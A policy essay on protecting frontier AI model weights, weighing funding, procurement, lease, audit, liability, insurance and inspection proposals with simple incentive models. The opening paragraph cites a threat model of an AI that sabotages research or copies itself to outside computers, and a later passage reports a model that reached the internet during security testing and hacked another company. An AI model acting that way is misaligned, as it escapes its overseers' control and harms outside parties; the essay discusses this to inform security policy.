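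Thiergart and colleagues describe a threat with no nuclear counterpart, an AI model that pursues aims its developer did not intend and tries to sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers. They expect defences against states to help a great deal against such a model, and their first draft adds none designed specifically for it. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents, programs that act on their own, among a data centre's insiders. Developers increasingly use these agents to write code and run experiments, so the question of who can access the weights now covers software as well as people.

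## Proposed incentives and oversight for sensitive computing

No law yet sets a firm security standard for AI developers, so they mostly decide for themselves how well to guard their models. Researchers and at least one developer's chief executive have proposed stronger measures. Most of these proposals are based on the claim that a company left to itself will spend less on security than the public needs.

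### Why companies spend too little

A developer whose model is stolen loses part of its lead over competitors. If the thief then uses the model for cyberattacks, others suffer the damage. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, a security researcher at RAND, gives the example of a foreign state that plants a back door in a model for use in wartime, which does the company no harm in peacetime. Nevo accepts that developers have strong reasons to protect their own property but argues that they would bear only a fraction of the possible harm. IAPS expects developers to underinvest in security for the same reason.

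Competition makes this worse, because a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind's published plan for models that could substantially help someone cause mass deaths called for only SL2 security, and OpenAI's plan did not commit the company to any specific security measures.

Making companies pay for the harm they cause is a limited remedy because a company cannot pay more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because either would take everything. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses because it can lose only the $100 million.

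In Shavell's model, the best level of care minimizes x + p(x) × L, where *x* is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and L is the harm. A company whose assets are worth less than L can lose only those assets, so it uses their value in place of L and takes less care. In an invented example, a theft would do $1 billion of harm, and spending *x* million dollars a year on security leaves a yearly chance of theft of 10/x. The company then spends √(10A) million dollars a year, where A is the amount it stands to lose, in millions of dollars.

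| Most the company can lose | Yearly spending on security | Yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $100 million | 10% |
| $360 million | $60 million | 17% |
| $160 million | $40 million | 25% |

The last two rows also describe a rich company that the law makes pay for only that part of the harm. For the largest developers, this is a likelier problem than being unable to pay. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.3 trillion in late November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, so it could pay for a $1 billion loss if it were held liable. A guard firm, a landlord or a start-up might not be able to. Even the largest developer could be unable to pay the damages after a catastrophe, since its share price would probably collapse at the same time.

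The failures at weapons plants and defence suppliers suggest four questions about any proposed remedy. Does one party control the whole chain, from the chips to the guards? Is security measured independently of the company? Would the overseer actually impose the sanction? Can the overseer inspect the site directly?

### Public money for SL5

Nevo wants the US government to fund a national effort over two to three years to make SL5 possible. The National Security Agency would help audit developers' software, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA would develop tools for rewriting insecure code, and the government would release some of its technology for making hardware tamper-proof. The aim is to have the tools ready in case they are needed, so developers would not have to use them all at once.

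Taxpayers would pay for the proposed incentives. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI Security Priorities* that developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and active help from national security agencies. Nevo is a senior author of that paper too, so a two-to-three-year sprint should be read as a start on SL5. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) estimates that AI data centres will need $2 billion in extra spending on cyber and physical defences by 2030.

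Public money makes most sense for things every developer needs, such as better-protected chips, because no single company would capture the benefit of inventing them. If the grants fail, it will probably be because developers don't use the tools. A grant can pay for an isolated network, but using it would slow the developer's researchers every day, and a company competing to stay ahead might put off switching it on. The government's only sanction would be to stop the grants, which are small compared with what a leading developer spends on computing. Grants would work better if developers also had a duty to use what the grants pay for once a model reaches an agreed level of capability.

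### Conditions on purchases and leases

The government can also set conditions as a customer. IAPS proposes a security standard for AI data centres that would start with current best practice and become stricter in stages. Governments could write it into purchasing and export rules, and companies that met it could also use it to prove their security to investors and insurers. Suppliers would pay for compliance at first and pass at least some of the cost on in their prices.

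The White House called for high-security data centre standards for military and intelligence use in July 2025, but they had not appeared by June 2026, according to the American Security Project. Federal AI systems in commercial clouds already have to meet the physical security rules of FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services. But no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre. A developer could therefore keep a well-guarded copy of its model for the government and a poorly guarded one for everyone else, and a thief would target the second. The condition should cover every copy of the weights, including those the government never uses.

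Unlike the other proposals, purchasing terms can draw on the False Claims Act, which rewards employees who expose a supplier's false statements. Insiders can therefore report faults that the overseer misses. The weakness is that the buyer may lack the resolve to enforce the terms, as when the Department of War suspended outside assessments of its suppliers because of the cost.

A lease gives the government a say over parts of the contracting chain that a purchase does not. NNSA's plan to put AI computing on leased land at Savannah River would make the government the landlord, with a direct say over fences, guards and repair crews. It could inspect the site without asking permission from each company in between. Its bargaining position should be strong at first, because electricity is scarce. The American Security Project reports an estimate that 60 percent of the data centre capacity planned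 for 2027 was at a standstill in May 2026, and a developer waiting for power has reason to accept strict terms. The government's position weakens once the machines are running, because it is unlikely to evict a tenant whose computing it wants. The lease should therefore include smaller penalties that an official would be willing to use, such as a daily charge for an overdue repair.

### Sites the government owns and a company runs

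Nevo's most expensive proposal is modelled on the arrangement the Department of Energy uses at its laboratories. The government would study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, build small pilot sites that run finished models, and then build full-scale facilities at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Companies would help operate them. In an emergency, the pilot sites could also hold a model that proved, after training, too dangerous to keep anywhere else.

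Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, goes further and proposes a project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would jointly train the most advanced models. Belfield argues that this would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by a single company or country.

Government ownership provides the clearest control, because one owner can set the terms for everyone on the site. It may not solve the other problems, since the government also owned Y-12 and its officials still did not press for repairs there.

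Dismissing the operator would be harder at an AI facility than at a weapons plant. When a new contractor takes over Y-12, most of the workforce stays, but an AI facility would probably depend on the developer's own researchers, who could leave with what they know. Size is another limit, since tens of billions of dollars is a small part of what Anthropic alone has agreed to spend on computing.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

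At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to have an internal team check its safeguards, an outside auditor or evaluator check them again, and an independent board committee make sure that problems get fixed. The accord names no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own outside reviewer and testing method.

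Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposes a law with mandatory testing and "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. Someone who is there every day is more likely to notice a dead camera or an inattentive escort than an assessor who visits once every three years.

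The developer usually pays for an audit, which creates the same conflict of interest as in the certification of defence suppliers. The field is also small. Experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked auditing protocols seventh in importance among the priorities for AI security. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells audits and security tests to AI developers, and the paper discloses that the company could profit from the recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The recommendations may well be right, but they would be more credible from people who could not profit from them.

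Testers also create risks. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that in August 2026 Meta said a "misconfiguration" during security testing by Irregular had let one of Meta's models reach the internet, where it hacked another company. Giving evaluators the same access as employees also adds to the number of insiders a foreign state could recruit.

Nevo proposes that the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA test strategically important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords. The companies would have to fix critical findings quickly. This proposal comes closest to letting the overseer check security directly. Four exercises a year are better suited to finding vulnerabilities than to proving that there are none. They would test the landlord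 and the guards as well as the developer, if every contract in the chain allowed it.

### Liability and insurance

Courts could make a careless developer pay after a theft. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei describes an approach under which companies would be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. He wants to keep existing liability alongside new regulation and thinks neither is enough alone.

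Shavell's model supports a negligence rule. Under strict liability, a company pays whenever it causes harm, so one that cannot pay in full takes too little care. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care pays nothing for harm, so it has more reason to take care. In the earlier example, proper care costs $100 million a year. Under strict liability, the company that can lose $360 million would spend $60 million a year on care and expect to lose another $60 million to thefts, for a total of $120 million. Under a negligence rule, it would do better to spend the $100 million. The company that can lose $160 million would still take too little care, because that would cost it only $80 million a year. Proper care becomes the better choice for companies that can lose more than $250 million.

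A court can apply such a rule only if it knows what proper care is, which is another reason to have a standard. The court also has to learn of the theft. According to IAPS, OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. A victim of a cyberattack would also have to show that the attacker used the stolen model, which may be impossible.

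Insurance could cover what a company cannot pay, but judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy it. A person with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 loss spends seven-tenths of the premium covering harm that would otherwise fall on someone else. Shavell (2005) therefore considered laws that require insurance or a minimum level of assets. An asset minimum would exclude the firms least able to pay, but it could also exclude a small firm doing valuable work.

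Insurers would then have to monitor their customers. If they can check a company's precautions cheaply, they will charge careless companies more, which encourages care. If they can't, insurance gives the company less reason to be careful, because the insurer now pays for losses. Shavell gives the example of a utility's training of its nuclear plant operators, which an insurer cannot easily observe. An insurer could confirm that a data centre has two doors and a working camera, but it would have as much trouble as a company that hires guards in judging whether they are alert. Few thefts of models have come to light, so it would also have little data for setting a price.

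### Inspection under international agreements

Belfield proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would check that each country regulates its most advanced AI developers, and its inspectors would eventually visit data centres. Countries without a certified regulatory system could not import the best chips. Member governments would pay for the agency, and developers would pay their own compliance costs.

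The threat is credible for now because few companies can make these chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers worldwide, while each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which limits nuclear exports, has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The threat will weaken if more countries learn to make advanced chips.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, studied what inspectors could confirm. Inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Most methods that need less access, such as chips that report their own location, would take years to develop. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower protections to work well.

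These inspections would mainly verify how much computing a country has and how it is used, so a developer could pass with badly guarded weights. They would also bring foreign officials into buildings that, under the SL5 standard, even most employees may not enter without an escort. But securing the weights would help verification in one way, because if weights cannot leave a data centre, inspectors who watch that building can be more confident that they are watching every copy. An agreement would have to settle who escorts the inspectors and what they may carry out, and a government that expected them to spy would probably refuse them entry.

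### A developer that slows itself down

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It did so mainly to protect its weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions. The company moved dozens of employees to security and safety work, plans to move more than 100 others, and is setting up highly restricted computing clusters, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

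Waiting for security to catch up is the opposite of what happened at Y-12, where the project manager put off dealing with the guards' complaints until after the new alarm system was running. When Anthropic waits, it loses time in what Amodei calls a race.

The problem is that Anthropic sets the standard, measures its own progress and decides when to resume. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when training begins. It still treats the delay as real, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the pause would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is a fair criticism of the delay as a way of slowing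 AI, but the delay's value as a security measure depends on how much harder the weights are to steal in January.

The company's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock at the close, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

A pledge like this would be worth more if the company published its security conditions before the pause and let its embedded evaluators decide whether it had met them. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training that poses an unacceptable risk, which would put the same pressure on companies that would never pause voluntarily.

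### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who controls the whole chain? | Is the measure independent? | Is the sanction credible? | Can the overseer see for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public money for SL5 | Nobody | Only if the government tests the result | Weak | Partly |
| Purchasing conditions | Nobody; the supplier answers for its part | Often self-scored | Weak when suppliers object to the cost | If the contract allows it |
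| Lease conditions | The landlord, for the site only | Yes, if the landlord inspects | Strong until the tenant moves in | Yes, for the buildings |
| Government-owned site | The government | Yes, if federal staff test | Weak, since few could replace the operator | Yes, with enough staff |
| Audit | Nobody; it covers the developer | Doubtful while the developer pays | Weak while voluntary | Through the auditor |
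| Liability and insurance | Nobody | Yes, a court decides | Strong up to the company's assets, if the theft comes to light | Only afterwards |
| International inspection | Governments, for chips | Yes | Strong while few countries make the chips | Yes, if admitted |
| Developer's own delay | Nobody; it covers the developer | No | None | No |

Combining arrangements can fill some of the gaps. A lease gives access to the site, for example, and government teams that stage test attacks could provide the independent measure of security. Credible sanctions are the hardest to find, which raises the question of how far an ordinary security contract could provide them.

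### What a security contract could do

The following contract is hypothetical and does not appear in any of the proposals above. A developer rents a whole campus and hires one company to supply the guards, alarms, cameras and escorts for repair crews. The developer reimburses the company's costs of $100 million a year, and the company can also earn a fee of up to $8 million.

| Part of the fee | Yearly amount | When the company gets it |
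|---|---|---|
| Fixed | $4 million | Every year |
| Tests | $2 million | In proportion to its results in tests by outsiders whom it does not choose |
| Holdback | $2 million | Five years later, unless a breach comes to light first |

If a breach is discovered, the company loses the entire holdback, which grows to $10 million by the end of the fifth year and stays there. If the theft of a model would do $1 billion of harm, the full holdback would equal 1 percent of the loss.

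An improvement that cuts the yearly chance of a breach by one percentage point is worth $10 million a year to the public (0.01 × $1 billion) and $100,000 a year to the company in expected fees (0.01 × $10 million). The developer would have to hold back $200 million a year, twice the cost of the security, to make the two equal.

The fee can still influence what the company focuses on. If the outside testers run 20 tests a year and each counts equally, one more pass earns $100,000, as much as the improvement does, and the company receives it within the year. Because the developer reimburses the cost of better security, the fee only has to give the company enough reason to look for weaknesses and propose repairs. The fee does not settle how much security to buy. The developer has to decide that, but it bears too small a share of the harm to choose well, so a public standard is needed.

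The holdback gives the company a reason to hide a breach. Leniency towards a company that reports itself would weaken that incentive, but it would also shrink the penalty. If an honest report cost the company only a tenth of the holdback, it would lose $1 million, or 0.1 percent of the harm. Accepting the smaller penalty is probably better, because the developer can change its passwords and warn the government only if it knows about the theft.

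A five-year holdback may also be too short. US officials reported in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, according to the American Security Project. A longer holdback would catch more breaches, but the company would value the money less. At a 10 percent discount rate, $2 million due in five years is worth about $1.24 million today.

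The contract would also have to specify which breaches reduce the guard company's fee. The company could not stop a support engineer abroad from copying the weights, for example, and putting its fee at risk for that would only lead it to charge more. An outside panel could decide who was responsible for a breach, using logs that the company cannot alter.

### Objections

Most of these proposals give the state more power over a few private companies. A government that can block training or enter a facility could use that power to favour a friendly company or to demand a model for itself. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power to block training but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so young. One safeguard would be to limit security inspectors to security matters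 and keep them separate from the agencies that buy AI. No single federal agency is responsible for data centres, according to the American Security Project, so Congress would have some freedom to set these limits.

Secrecy is a harder problem. A published list of weaknesses would help attackers, and the intelligence agencies would not want to reveal how they broke in. But if nobody outside sees the results, the public has to trust the overseer as well as the company. An agency could publish how many tests it ran, how many got past security, and how many repairs are overdue, without revealing the weaknesses. The full findings would also be a target for theft, and IAPS notes that foreign states often breach even high-security government systems.

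At $108 million a year, the invented contract would equal about 0.6 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing at its rate in the first half of 2026. SL5 would cost far more, mostly by slowing research, and critics fear that China would overtake a slower American industry. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers closely. It concludes that limits on computing or on automated research would shrink the American lead without necessarily eliminating it. These are one analyst's estimates. The article lists theft as one way to follow closely, so better security may recover some of the lead lost to slower research.

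The most immediate problem is a shortage of qualified inspectors. Defence suppliers already face a shortage of ordinary assessors, and people who can imitate a state intelligence service are much rarer. Many already work for the developers or sell services to them. However, advanced AI is concentrated, and Belfield counts five to ten companies that matter most. If ten companies each faced a simulated attack by government testers every quarter, and each attack took ten specialists four weeks, the work would take 1,600 person-weeks a year, or about 35 people. A government could find that many, but it would have to pay them enough to turn down offers from the companies they test.
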